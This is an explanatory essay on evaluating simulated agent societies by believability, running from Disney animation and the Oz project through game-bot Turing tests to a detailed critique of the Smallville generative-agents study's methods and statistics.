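# Believability as a Test of Simulated Agent Societies

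## What does it mean to evaluate a simulated society?

A simulated agent society is a simulation in which many characters share a virtual world and a language model produces what each of them says and does. The characters hold conversations, make plans, go to work and refer to what happened the day before. People build these simulations for games and interactive fiction, for social science, and for testing AI systems. The best-known early example is Smallville, a town of twenty-five characters built for *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), which evaluated the characters by how believable people found them.

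Several later projects adopted that standard, but it is unclear what a high believability score means. It may mean only that the characters are well written, or also that real people or real AI systems would behave the same way. Evidence for the first conclusion may not be evidence for the second.

### Language models, agent-based models and generative agents

A language model is a program fitted to a very large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. To produce a passage, it starts from a text called the prompt, adds a likely next word, and repeats. If the prompt describes a tired pharmacist at closing time, the continuation will resemble what tired pharmacists say in the text the model was fitted to. The program picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different text on different runs. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in their review, *Validation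 is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, that a next-word predictor has no internal mechanism for checking that its output is correct.

Agent-based models, in which social patterns arise from the actions of many individual agents, are much older. Larooij and Törnberg illustrate the idea with a flock of starlings. Programmers in the 1980s found that a simulated flock forms by itself if each bird responds to its neighbours, while no single set of equations for the whole flock would work. The economist Thomas Schelling used the same approach in the early 1970s to study how segregated neighbourhoods arise.

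Social scientists' main complaints about such models were that the agents followed simple if-then rules that left out memory, belief and storytelling, and that modellers often chose the rules because they seemed sensible, without data to support them. A model that reproduces a pattern also shows only that its rules are enough to produce it. Other rules might produce the same pattern, and the real cause might be among them.

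A generative agent is a simulated character whose actions and speech come from a language model, usually with a stored memory and plans. Generative agents answer the first complaint, at least on the surface, because they can argue, reminisce and change their minds. The second complaint remains because their behaviour comes from a network with billions of parameters, and nobody can easily say why a given prompt led to a given reply. Verbs such as "decide" and "remember" are shorthand here, as Park and colleagues say of similar language in their own paper, and do not imply human-like agency.

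### One time step in a simulated town

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models* (Sen, Ahnert and colleagues, 2025) divides a simulation into input, process and output. The input is the world at the start: the characters, the setting, and the rules for who can interact with whom. The process is a series of time steps. The output is the final state, from which the researcher computes the quantity of interest.

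In an invented town of twenty agents, Rosa, the baker, pins up a notice on Thursday morning for a party at the bakery on Saturday at six. Tomas, the postman, is walking past. In the design that Park and colleagues used, his next time step would run roughly as follows.

1. **Perceive.** The server that runs the town finds every agent and object within a set distance of Tomas and adds them to his memory as plain sentences, such as "Rosa is pinning a notice to the bakery door".
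2. **Retrieve memories.** The memory soon holds far more sentences than a prompt should contain. The program scores them all and passes on the highest-scoring ones that fit.
3. **Plan.** Tomas already has a plan for the day. The language model wrote it in five to eight broad entries and then broke these down into pieces of five to fifteen minutes. The program now prompts the model with the new observation and the retrieved memories: should Tomas carry on, or react? If he reacts, the model rewrites the plan from that moment.
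4. **Act.** The model produces a sentence such as "Tomas is asking Rosa about the party", and the program turns it into movement on the map. If the action involves another agent, the model writes the conversation one turn at a time, drawing on what each speaker remembers about the other.
5. **Update the world.** The server records the new positions and changes the state of any object in use. Then the next step begins.

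The scoring in the second step is simple arithmetic:

*score = recency + importance + relevance*

The program first rescales recency, importance and relevance to between 0 and 1, and it weights them equally. It multiplies recency by 0.995 for every hour of game time since it last retrieved the memory, so after a full day recency is about 89% of its starting value. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is new; cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. So when Tomas runs into a friend on Friday and they discuss the weekend, his memory of the party should outrank his memory of breakfast, and he may well mention the party. News of the party can spread through the town this way, even though none of the code is about parties.

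Park and colleagues gave their agents plans because they found that an agent without one could act believably at each moment but not over time. An agent called Klaus, for example, would eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve, and again at one.

In Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, a "Game Master" borrowed from tabletop role-playing games determines what follows from the agents' actions. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) explain that a designer can constrain the Game Master with fixed code, let it follow whatever its language model produces, or choose something in between. Without constraints, the model writes both the agents' behavior and the world's response to it.

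### Three uses for one transcript

Suppose the transcript, the full record of actions and conversations, shows that by Saturday night fourteen of the twenty agents had heard about the party and nine had come. It also shows that two neighbours who had not spoken for years made up at the party. Whether this is a good simulation depends on what somebody wanted it for.

Vezhnevets and colleagues sort the users of such systems into Dramatists, Simulationists and Evaluationists, adapting a scheme that Edwards (2004) devised for role-playing games. A Dramatist wants a good story, so asks whether an audience accepts Rosa and Tomas as characters and cares what happens to them. The designer is free to cheat by having the Game Master give a villain advance knowledge of the plot, or bend the town's physical rules to make a scene work. The reconciliation over the cake succeeds if readers enjoy it, regardless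 of how often estranged neighbours make up in real life.

A Simulationist wants a model of real people, and so asks whether about nine in twenty real residents would come to a party announced like this, and whether the news would spread by the same routes. Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish forecasting the outcome, by whatever means, from getting the mechanism right. If the mechanism is right, a researcher can change something (Rosa puts up the notice a day later, say) and trust the difference that results. The reconciliation, as a single event, interests a Simulationist mainly if such events happen about as often in real life as in the simulation.

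An Evaluationist compares AI systems. The same town, with the same starting conditions, could run once with each of two language models in charge of Rosa, and the model that got more guests to come would win. Predicting what AI agents will do in real use is a closely related but further purpose. A deployed agent is an AI agent doing real work or acting on real systems, outside a test. A company about to hand its staff calendar to one wants to know whether it will double-book people or pester those who asked to be left alone. The company can learn this from a ranking in an invented town only if behaviour in the town carries over to the office.

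We can therefore ask three questions about the party, namely whether it convinces an audience, whether people would behave this way, and whether AI agents would. The last two are easy to confuse because both are about prediction, but they differ in how they treat the language model's own habits. A researcher predicting people uses Tomas to represent a real postman, so the model's habits make the prediction less accurate. A researcher predicting AI agents is studying those habits, and the postman is only a role the model is playing. If Tomas accepts every invitation with the same polite enthusiasm, that is an error in a simulation of people but may be a finding about AI agents.

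Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that one software library can serve their three kinds of user equally well, but one scenario cannot. Their argument draws on game design, and they do not test it by experiment. In the party example, bending a rule so that the neighbours meet at the right moment helps the story but makes the attendance figures unreliable.

### Believability and its neighbours

Believability is the degree to which an observer accepts a character's behaviour as that of a living, coherent individual. The word comes from the character arts, and Mateas (1999), in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, warns against confusing it with realism, since Bugs Bunny is believable but not realistic. For Mateas, an agent succeeds if the audience finds it believable, whereas AI research usually looks for measurements that do not depend on an audience. An audience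 therefore cannot really be wrong about believability the way it can be wrong about how many people go to parties.

Plausibility is an observer's judgement that an event or behaviour could happen, without any claim about how often it does. It is plausible that nine guests turn up, that all twenty do, or that none do if it rains, so plausibility cannot help anyone choose between these outcomes. The nearest technical term is face validity, which Sargent (2012), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, describes as asking people who know the real system whether the model and its behaviour seem reasonable.

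Narrative interest is how far a run makes a story worth watching or retelling. *Tellability*, an entry in a handbook of narrative theory, cites the psychologist Jerome Bruner's view that a tale worth telling has to breach an expected script. The entry adds that context matters too, since yesterday's news may not be worth telling today. Even so, the two neighbours and their cake make a better story than a dozen uneventful chats about bread, but the chats make up most of the data for estimating what usually happens.

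A simulation is accurate to the extent that it agrees with reference data, the records of real behaviour that a researcher compares it against. Suppose records from similar real towns show that one in three people who hear about such a party attend. About five of the fourteen residents who heard about it should then have attended. The simulated nine is nearly double that, though every scene in the transcript might be as believable as before.

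A confound is something other than the quality of interest that raises or lowers a score. Researchers can identify confounds only after they have said what the score is meant to measure. If raters are supposed to judge whether agents remember their invitations, but prefer one version of the town because its jokes are better, wit is a confound. For a Dramatist, though, the jokes might be part of what the study set out to measure.

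### Operational validity

Simulation engineers faced this problem long before language models. Sargent defines operational validation as determining whether a model's output has "the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose" across the conditions in which it is intended to be used. A model can meet this standard without being realistic in every respect, so a model of party attendance can leave out how the cake tastes.

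This standard is also stricter than it looks, because Sargent wants modellers to name the output that matters and the acceptable error before they build the model, or very early in the process. For Rosa's town, that might mean predicting average attendance to within two guests of the real figure, in towns of twenty to fifty people, for parties announced by a notice or by word of mouth. A model that is accurate for notices but not for word of mouth is invalid for that intended range. A model that passes many such tests may still fail the next one. If modellers use a model to answer several questions, they need to check it separately for each one.

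Any such test can produce two kinds of error. Sargent calls the probability of rejecting a valid model "model builder's risk" and the probability of accepting an invalid one "model user's risk", and insists on keeping the second small. Sargent also distinguishes validity from credibility, the confidence users need before they will rely on a model. A lively town could raise that confidence without making the attendance figure more accurate.

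Believability can still be a suitable measure. If a simulation is meant to convince an audience, a believability rating directly measures the response that matters. Using the same rating to predict attendance requires a further argument connecting what the raters noticed with how many people come.

### Kinds of validation

Larooij and Törnberg use two distinctions to sort the ways of checking a model. Internal validation looks at the model's own coherence and behaviour, while external validation brings in something from outside, such as data or human judges. Subjective validation rests on judgement, and objective validation on statistical comparison. An earlier version of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, crosses the two distinctions to give four boxes. Applied to the party, they look like this:

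| | Subjective | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal** | A researcher watches a replay and reasons about why the news spread | Sensitivity analysis: change a setting and measure how far attendance moves |
| **External** | Human raters judge whether Tomas is believable | A statistical test of attendance against records of real parties |

A sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs and settings to see which results depend on them. Sen and colleagues point to two that matter for generative agents, the wording of the prompts and the order in which agents take their turns. If rephrasing Tomas's description makes attendance at the party vary between three and seventeen, the original result of nine meant very little. If attendance stays near nine, the result is stable but may still be wrong, because the analysis doesn't compare it with a real party.

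Human ratings are external because the raters come from outside the model, but that label can make them sound closer to a comparison with data than they are. Raters judge by their own sense of how people behave. A significance test can show that a hundred raters consistently preferred one version of Tomas, but it doesn't turn their impressions into records of behavior. Larooij and Törnberg themselves treat the labels as rough guides, not strict categories.

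Sargent notes that when nobody can collect data on the real system, modellers usually can't reach very high confidence in a model of it, and have to rely on exploring the model's behaviour and comparing it with other models. Researchers can count real parties easily enough, but they have no records of AI agents that no one has yet deployed.

Larooij and Törnberg propose a minimum standard for cases where data do exist. The check should concern the outcome or mechanism the model is meant to inform, and it should draw on human data or preregistered experimental benchmarks. The results should hold over several runs, with some sensitivity checks where feasible. A believability rating of Tomas from a single run, offered as evidence about attendance, meets none of these requirements.

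## Where did believability come from, and how did game researchers measure it?

Believability came to computing from film animation. In his lecture *Believability vs. Accuracy* (2024), Park, first author of *Generative Agents*, traces the idea to the Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston. Their book *Disney Animation: The Illusion of Life* (1981) described drawings that "appear to think and make decisions and act of their own volition" and could make an audience laugh or even cry.

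Loyall's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Believable Agents* (1997), drew heavily on their book. According to the animators, cartoon characters before 1930 thought only in response to something that had just happened to them. The book tells how an animator then drew the cartoon dog Pluto looking into the camera and snorting without provocation, which made him seem to have a mind.

The animators wanted their characters to be convincing rather than accurate. Walt Disney would ask for more realism and then complain that the drawings weren't exaggerated enough, and one artist concluded that by realism he meant something more convincing. Thomas and Johnston thought that if they had drawn real deer in *Bambi*, nobody would have believed in them as characters, because real deer have so little scope for acting. They drew what people imagine a deer looks like and gave it a personality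 to match.

### What the Oz project asked of a character

The computer scientist Joseph Bates brought the idea into artificial intelligence through the Oz project at Carnegie Mellon, which he led from the late 1980s and which aimed to let people take part in dramatic stories as well as watch them. His article *The role of emotion in believable agents* (1994) is the usual reference for the term. A survey of agent technology quotes his definition of believable agents as those that "provide the illusion of life, thus permitting the audience's suspension of disbelief". The digital media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin remarks that Oz may be most famous for an experiment that needed no computers. A human director and actors performed an interactive drama so that the team could learn what software would have to do (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008, *EP 8.4*).

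Loyall's thesis contains the project's fullest list of requirements, most of them from animators, actors and playwrights. It begins with personality, meaning all the details of behaviour, thought and emotion that define an individual. In *Casablanca*, Rick and Captain Renault both drink, but seemingly for different reasons and in very different ways. A character also needs emotional reactions that suit its personality. *Building Emotional Characters for Interactive Drama*, another Oz paper, compares characters without emotion to the "flat" ones in novels. A believable character acts on its own drives, as Pluto did, and changes over time while remaining itself. It behaves differently with different acquaintances, and its face, posture and voice are consistent with one another.

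Human actors also bring abilities that a script doesn't need to spell out, such as walking and talking at the same time, and a programmer has to supply these. The character must appear to have goals and react at a believable speed. A reply that always came a minute late would spoil the effect, and one that came too fast might also spoil it. Intelligence is not a central requirement, and Loyall points out that it would undermine a character like Elmer Fudd.

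Loyall wrote a programming language, Hap, in which an author could specify such details by writing several behaviours for each goal and attaching conditions to them. A character called Wolf, for example, dislikes showing sadness. If Wolf's sadness passes a set level and Wolf wants the answer "yes", the program chooses a self-deprecating form of question, beginning "You wouldn't want to...". If Wolf becomes angry halfway through, the program abandons the sentence and starts again with "You want to play, don't you?" An emotion module stores the sadness as a number, and the audience can detect it only from the phrasing. Loyall had not yet built a complete agent that spoke this way, but the example shows how closely the designers meant to control each effect.

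That control separates Oz from agent-based modelling. Mateas objected to systems whose high-level behaviour emerges from simple low-level rules, because the artist has to guess at rules and wait to see what they produce. Loyall was just as wary of general solutions, observing that nobody goes to see Inspector Clouseau because he solves the "believable character" problem in general. Thomas and Johnston even held that no two characters should do something the same way. That is good advice for a film, but a researcher who followed it in a model of a town would end up with eccentric residents and learn little about what people there usually do.

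Loyall called the evaluation of believability "fundamentally subjective" and compared it to reviewing an actor's Macbeth. The project's main evidence came from the Woggles, ball-shaped creatures shown at the Boston Computer Museum for about a year. The program controlled three of them and a visitor controlled a fourth. Museum staff estimated that about 30,000 people used the exhibit. They recalled that visitors who "got it" usually played for five to ten minutes, a long time for a public exhibit, while others just saw bouncing balls and moved on. This evidence relies on staff recollections, and the five to ten minutes applies only to visitors who already liked the Woggles. *How Far Are We from Believable AI Agents?* (Xiao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) kept the "suspend disbelief" definition for language-model agents but measured how accurately and steadily the agents answered questions about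 their characters.

### Believing in a character and believing in a player

Many game researchers wanted an opponent that people would take for another person. In *Assessing Believability*, Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues call this player believability, the belief that a human is controlling the figure on the screen. They contrast it with character believability, the belief that the character itself is real. Daniel Livingstone had made a similar distinction in 2006, in *Turing's Test and Believable AI in Games*, between programs that should pass for human players and programs that should play a convincing role.

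Nobody watching Mario in Nintendo's *Super Mario Bros* thinks he is alive, but they may well think a person is controlling him. The timing of his jumps matters a great deal to that judgement, while the graphics hardly matter. By contrast, audiences accept Bugs Bunny as a character without supposing that anyone is controlling him.

Togelius and colleagues use "character believability" more strictly than the Oz group would have. They require viewers to take the character for a living being, which calls for a very high degree of realism. Their examples are computer-generated figures in films such as *The Lord of the Rings*. Bugs Bunny is believable in the Oz sense but would not meet this requirement. Park's lecture draws on both traditions, taking its idea of believability from Bates but describing the evaluation of generative agents as essentially a behavioural Turing test.

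How hard it is for a program to pass for a human player depends on the game. A chess player transmits only a few bits of information per turn. Someone playing a first-person shooter moves a mouse continuously and often presses several keys a second, so the program has much more behaviour to imitate. *Diplomacy* is harder still, because players have to negotiate with one another in words. Experienced players are also better at spotting programs, because they know how game programs tend to behave.

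### Ratings, votes and comparisons

Togelius and colleagues distinguish three kinds of question an experimenter can ask: yes-or-no (is a human playing?), rating (how believable was that?), and comparison (which of these was more believable?). *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) reviews studies of each kind. A bot here is a game character controlled by a program.

- **Yes or no.** John Laird and John Duchi recorded games of the shooter *Quake* from the player's point of view, some played by people and some by bots. Judges watched the tapes and correctly identified humans in 16 of 18 cases but bots in only 27 of 48. They also gave ratings.
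- **Rating.** Gorman and colleagues showed people short clips and had them rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the player was human. They combined the answers with each viewer's gaming experience into a "believability index", on which their bots did as well as people.
- **Comparison.** Soni and Hingston had people play against standard bots and against bots trained on recordings of human play. The players found the trained bots both more humanlike and more fun.

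A yes-or-no answer is clear but carries little information. Ratings carry more, but one judge may give a 4 where another would give a 3, a problem that comparisons largely avoid. Asking during play interrupts the game, while asking at the end relies on memory. Judges may also get better at spotting bots after they have seen a few.

The experimenter must also decide whether the judge should play or only watch. Togelius and colleagues favour watching, because a judge who plays affects the other player's behaviour and has less attention for judging. They tried this at a Hong Kong games show in 2010, where sixty audience members watched 20- to 30-second videos of a short *Super Mario Bros* level and voted on whether each player was a human or a computer. The one human player got 22 votes for "human", 32 for "computer" and 6 undecided. The best bot got 17, 30 and 13.

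Togelius and colleagues took the human's first place as a sign that people can judge believability by watching. The ranking is correct, but it is weak evidence because there was only one human player and he led by only five votes. Most of the audience mistook him for a bot, perhaps partly because the game encourages any competent player to run forward and jump when necessary. A bot that jumped constantly got no "human" votes.

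### A Turing test with guns

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing meant it to replace the question of whether machines can think, and researchers have since tried versions of it on language models. Hingston adapted Turing's game into a contest for bots, the 2K BotPrize. The contest tested only whether a bot could appear human, and Hingston did not claim that a winning bot would be intelligent. Hingston wanted humanlike bots because players get frustrated with an opponent that never misses and soon learn to exploit one that is predictable.

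The first BotPrize, in 2008, used the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Five judges, five bots and five human players took part, and each of the five rounds went as follows.

1. The organisers put one judge, one bot and one human player into each game, with the judges in a separate room.
2. The software gave every character the same appearance and a random name such as "player265". Chat was switched off, since conversation would have given the bots away.
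3. All three fought for ten minutes. The human players had a cash prize to win and instructions to play normally, so they were not trying to help the judge.
4. Each judge rated both opponents on a five-step scale that ran from "not a very humanlike bot" to "human", and wrote down the reasons.

To pass, a bot needed the top rating from four of its five judges. Judges could call both opponents human, so a person could in principle score 100%. Hingston set the threshold at 80% to allow for mistakes.

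No bot passed, although two fooled two judges each. Every human player had a higher average rating than every bot, which is good evidence that the judges could see a real difference. Their written reasons show that they did well when they looked for missing or stupid behaviour, such as getting stuck on a wall, and when they took aggression and good tactics as signs of a person. They did badly when they relied on skill or predictability. One judge marked down a human for running in perfect circles. Judges also sometimes refused to believe that a person could play so well, and programmers could fool them by building in mistakes.

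### More human than the humans

Later contests moved the judging into the game. Players used an extra weapon, a judging gun, to tag each opponent as human or bot. A player's humanness score was the percentage of judgements that labelled the player human, and a bot needed more than 50% to win the main prize. In 2012, two bots passed that threshold for the first time. The University of Texas at Austin's *Artificially intelligent game bots pass the Turing Test on Turing's centenary* (2012) gives the human average in the table, and *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, gives the bots' scores.

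| Player | Humanness score |
|---|---|
| MirrorBot | 52.2% |
| UT^2 | 51.9% |
| Human players, on average | 40% |
| ICE-CIG2012 | 36.0% |
| NeuroBot | 26.1% |
| GladiatorBot | 21.7% |
| AMISBot | 16.0% |

The two winners used different methods. UT^2, from the University of Texas, replayed recorded human movements to explore the map and to free itself when stuck. Its programmers limited its aim and had it pretend to take part in the judging. MirrorBot copied people directly. *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots* (Polceanu, Mora and colleagues, 2016) explains that it looked for an opponent who was not attacking it, recorded that player's movements, and played them back in mirror image after a delay about as long as human visual perception takes. A judge who stopped shooting to take a closer look might therefore see their own movements mirrored. In 2008, judges had taken signs of adapting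 to an opponent as human, and mirroring would make a bot appear to adapt without any model of the opponent. Discover's *In Artificial Intelligence Competition, Two Bots Pass for Human* (2012) reports that researchers credited the win to programming the bots to be less than perfect.

Gizmodo objected that human players should have scored 100%. That would require judges who never made mistakes, but the human players' score of 40% is low enough to take the objection seriously, because it means the judges called real people bots more often than they called them human. A bot cannot be more like a human player than human players are, so a bot that outscored them most likely came closer to what the judges expected a human to look like.

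Even the bots' lead over the humans is uncertain. Schrum and colleagues give 23 judgements for MirrorBot and 27 for UT^2, so the scores correspond to 12 of 23 and 14 of 27. One different verdict would have put either bot below 50%. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 33% to 71% for MirrorBot and from 34% to 69% for UT^2, and both include the human average of 40%. Keay (2012), relaying the university's news, wrote that UT^2 had seemed more human than half of its human opponents, so it did not beat them all.

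The test may also have changed how the people played. Togelius and colleagues had made this criticism of the 2010 contest, where some players concentrated on the fighting and others on the judging. One person who played to do well at the judging game got a lower humanness score than every bot. If the humans in a contest don't play as they normally would, their score is a poor baseline.

The 2014 contest combined judgements made during play with judgements by people watching. Players judged the human contestants to be human 16.6% of the time on average, and the bots 12.8%. Watchers did so 68.0% and 63.6% of the time. The watchers' scores were about fifty percentage points higher, but the gap between people and bots was about four points in both groups. On the combined score, none of the four humans reached 50%, and MirrorBot, unchanged since 2012, came second overall. One map had low gravity,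 so players spent much of their time gliding through the air, and even the humans looked like bots. Polceanu and colleagues conclude that a humanness score makes sense only in comparison with other players under the same conditions. By that reasoning, neither a fixed pass mark of 50% nor a believability score without a human baseline is meaningful.

### When the impression and the process differ

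Such a score records an impression, which may be a poor guide to how the program works. Wardrip-Fruin's book *Expressive Processing* (2009) describes three ways the impression can relate to the program's workings, and names each after a well-known program.

In the Eliza effect, the audience believes that a system is more complex than it is. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed and reusing their words in its replies. Some users felt that it understood them. The illusion tends to fail once people play with the program for a while, because an unexpected input can produce nonsense that reveals how simple the program is.

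In the opposite case, the Tale-Spin effect, a complex process looks simple from the outside. James Meehan's Tale-Spin, from 1976, gave its characters goals, states and relationships, planned how they would pursue those goals, and printed the result as a story resembling a simple Aesop fable. Readers saw a few flat sentences and almost nothing of the planning. Similarly, some visitors saw the Woggles only as bouncing balls and missed the goals and emotions that the Oz group had programmed.

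In the SimCity effect, named after the city-building game, people come to understand how a program works by using it. A player raises taxes or moves a power station, watches what happens, and gradually forms a fairly accurate idea of the rules. *The Sims* (2000), by the same designer, Will Wright, applies this to simulated people, and it was one of the models for Smallville. Its characters have needs such as hunger and sleep, which the game displays as bars, and they choose activities to meet those needs. A player can soon see why a character has gone to the fridge. But the characters talk in a made-up language, so players imagine conversations that the program never composed.

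Faking intelligence is fine in entertainment. Hingston reports a talk in which Jason Hutchens, a game programmer, said developers are happy to cheat because their creations only have to look intelligent. Togelius and colleagues add that nobody had clearly shown that humanlike characters make games more appealing, so a designer who wants players to have fun should also measure whether they do.

A viewer may rate a character highly because they understood it or because they imagined most of it. Finding out which requires changing the situation and seeing whether the character still copes. A judge in the 2008 BotPrize did this with a trick for escaping opponents that depended on a peculiarity of the map. The trick worked on the bots, but the human players saw what the judge was doing and countered it.

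## What did the Smallville study test, and what did it find?

Park and colleagues applied the Oz group's standard to language models in 2023 and evaluated the residents of Smallville in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they interviewed the agents and had people rank the answers by believability. They also let all 25 agents interact for two game days and counted how many had heard the news, how many knew each other, and how many came to a party.

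The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because GPT-4 was still open only to invited developers. Simulating the two game days took several real days and cost thousands of dollars. Today's models are far more capable, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but other researchers later copied the design.

### Observations, plans and reflections

The researchers wrote a paragraph about each agent, and the program split it into the agent's first memories. John Lin, for example, runs the pharmacy, loves his family and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The program then adds whatever John perceives to the same list, called the memory stream, as an observation. The stream also holds his reflections and his plans, which prevent mistakes such as eating lunch three times.

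A reflection is a general conclusion that the language model draws from an agent's memories. The program adds up the importance scores of recent events and starts a round of reflection when the total passes 150, which happened two or three times a day. It gives the model the agent's latest 100 memories and prompts it for three high-level questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and prompts the model for insights and the numbers of the memories that support them. One insight was that Klaus Mueller, a student, is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program stores the insights with the other memories, so later reflections can build on them.

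Suppose a user asks Klaus which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. If he can draw only on observations, he picks Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour he runs into most often but never really talks to. When he can also draw on reflections, he picks Maria, who shares his interest in research.

### The interviews

An ablation study removes parts of a system to find out how much each contributes. Park and colleagues compared their full system with three reduced versions: one without reflections, one without reflections or plans, and one with no access to the memory stream at all. The last of these stood in for earlier language-model characters. Each version answered questions of five kinds, and the researchers wrote five questions of each kind:

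- self-knowledge, such as "Describe your typical weekday schedule in broad strokes"
- memory, such as "Who is running for mayor?"
- plans, such as "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?"
- reactions, such as "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?"
- reflections, such as whom the agent would like to spend time with, and why

Crowdworkers wrote a fifth set of answers. A different worker for each of the 25 agents watched a replay of the agent's life, looked through its memory stream and answered in its voice. The first author checked the workers' answers to one question, about the weekday schedule, and had new workers redo the responses for four agents because the originals were incoherent or out of character.

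The researchers then recruited 100 raters in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each rater watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent and could consult its full memory stream. For one question of each kind, the rater read the answers from all five sources and ranked the sources from most to least believable. The study used a within-subjects design, meaning that every rater compared all five sources.

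### From rankings to ratings

Rankings show the order of the answers but not how far apart they are, so Park and colleagues estimated the distances with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft Research developed to match players of similar ability on Xbox Live. They treated each rater's ranking as a game with five players. The system estimates each player's skill as a bell curve with centre μ and width σ, where σ is the uncertainty of the estimate. After every game, μ rises for each opponent the player beat and falls for each one it lost to, and a surprising result moves it further than an expected one. More games usually make σ smaller. The margin of victory has no effect, so a rater who found one answer slightly better counts the same as one who found it far better.

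Ratings become easier to interpret as chances of winning. Lee's *TrueSkill* (2018), a free software version of the system, comes with this formula for two players, A and B:

*P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))*

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the rating gap into a probability, and β sets how much performance varies from game to game. By default, players start with a rating of 25 and β is about 4.17. The study's five ratings average about 25, which suggests it used a similar scale. If it used the defaults, the ratings imply the chances in the last column.

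| Source of the answers | μ | σ | Chance that the full system ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| No memory stream | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

So raters would still prefer the version without reflections about three times in ten.

Park and colleagues used a Kruskal-Wallis test on the raw ranks to check whether the sources differed by more than chance would explain, and they did (H(4) = 150.29, p < 0.001). The researchers then compared the sources in pairs using Dunn's test, corrected for multiple comparisons. Every pair differed at p < 0.001 except the crowdworkers and the version with no memory stream, so the study doesn't show which of those two was better.

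The Kruskal-Wallis test assumes independent groups, but these ranks depend on one another, because a rater who puts one source first has to put the others lower. The Friedman test is the usual choice for such data. If each rater gave one complete ranking, the published H converts to a Friedman statistic of about 120, well above the roughly 18 needed for significance at the same level, so the result holds. The same calculation gives a Kendall's W of about 0.3, where 0 means that raters had no preference in common and 1 means that they all gave the same ranking. The raters therefore had a clear shared preference but also disagreed a good deal.

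That is hard to reconcile with the study's effect size of d = 8.16 between the full system and the version with no memory stream. Cohen's d normally divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores, so a value of 8 would mean almost no overlap between the two sets of scores. Here the divisor came from TrueSkill's σ, which measures uncertainty about a rating. More raters would normally shrink σ and raise d, even if opinion stayed just as divided. The published ratings also don't reproduce the reported d, since a gap of 8.68 points divided by a typical σ of 0.71 gives about 12. The 93% in the table is a better guide to how often a rater would prefer the full system.

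### What the raters were judging

The raters ranked what agents said in interviews. They had seen a replay of the agent's life, but it was the same replay for every answer they ranked, because only the full system had run in the town. When Klaus says he would turn off the stove if his breakfast were burning, the answer is believable, but it doesn't show that he would do it. The researchers did try something similar in the town. They changed the state of Isabella's stove to "burning", and she turned it off and made breakfast again, but the raters didn't score that scene or any other.

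All four versions answered from the same two days of memories. Separate runs would have sent the agents down different paths and made their answers hard to compare. Park and colleagues call the measured differences a conservative estimate, because a reduced version would not have followed the same path. That is reasonable if a weaker agent would have collected poorer memories in its own run. For plans, though, sharing memories may have favoured the full system. Raters could read its plans in the memory stream, so if Klaus planned to be in the library at six, an answer that mentioned the library looked right. A version that couldn't see the plan had to guess, but in its own run it would have had no such plan to contradict. The experiment also can't show what a town without reflection or planning would have been like.

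The researchers removed reflections before plans, so no version had reflections without plans. The ratings therefore show what plans add only for an agent without reflections. By the formula above, adding plans gives that agent a 58% chance of ranking above one with neither, which is a modest gain. The study also gives each source a single rating rather than one for each kind of question, so the full system's lead may come mostly from questions about memory or mostly from some other kind.

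An answer could also be believable and wrong. Rajiv, a painter, had heard that Sam was running in the election but said he hadn't been following it closely. A busy painter might say that, and a rater would have to search Rajiv's memories to notice the mistake. Isabella knew about Sam's candidacy but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, apparently because the language model's general knowledge included the eighteenth-century economist of the same name. Other mistakes were easier to spot. For example, Tom remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but wasn't sure there was a party.

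The crowdworkers' low rating attracted attention because it seems to put the program ahead of people. *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), correctly describes the comparison as one with humans pretending to be the agents. The crowdworkers were paid strangers who had to get to know an invented person from a replay and a long list of memories, while the program could search that list for each question. Park and colleagues meant them as a check on basic competence, not as the best that people can do. A professional writer, or someone answering questions about their own week, might have done much better.

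### Two days in Smallville

At the start of the two-day run, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella, who runs the cafe, knew about her Valentine's Day party. At the end, the researchers asked all 25 agents about both. Eight knew about Sam's candidacy and thirteen knew about the party, including Sam and Isabella. For every "yes", the researchers found the conversation in which the agent had heard the news, which confirmed that the agent had not made it up. They don't describe a similar check for "no" answers, and Rajiv's answer about the election shows that an agent can hear something and later fail to retrieve it. The counts may therefore understate how many agents had heard the news.

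To measure relationships, the researchers asked every agent whether it knew of each of the others, and counted a pair as connected if both said yes. Network density is the share of possible pairs that are connected:

*density = 2E / (V(V − 1))*

The 25 agents form 300 possible pairs. Network density, the share of those pairs who knew of each other, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to 222. Of 453 answers about knowing other agents, six (1.3%) were hallucinations. The question is easy to answer yes to, though, since knowing of someone can mean friendship or a single chat in the park.

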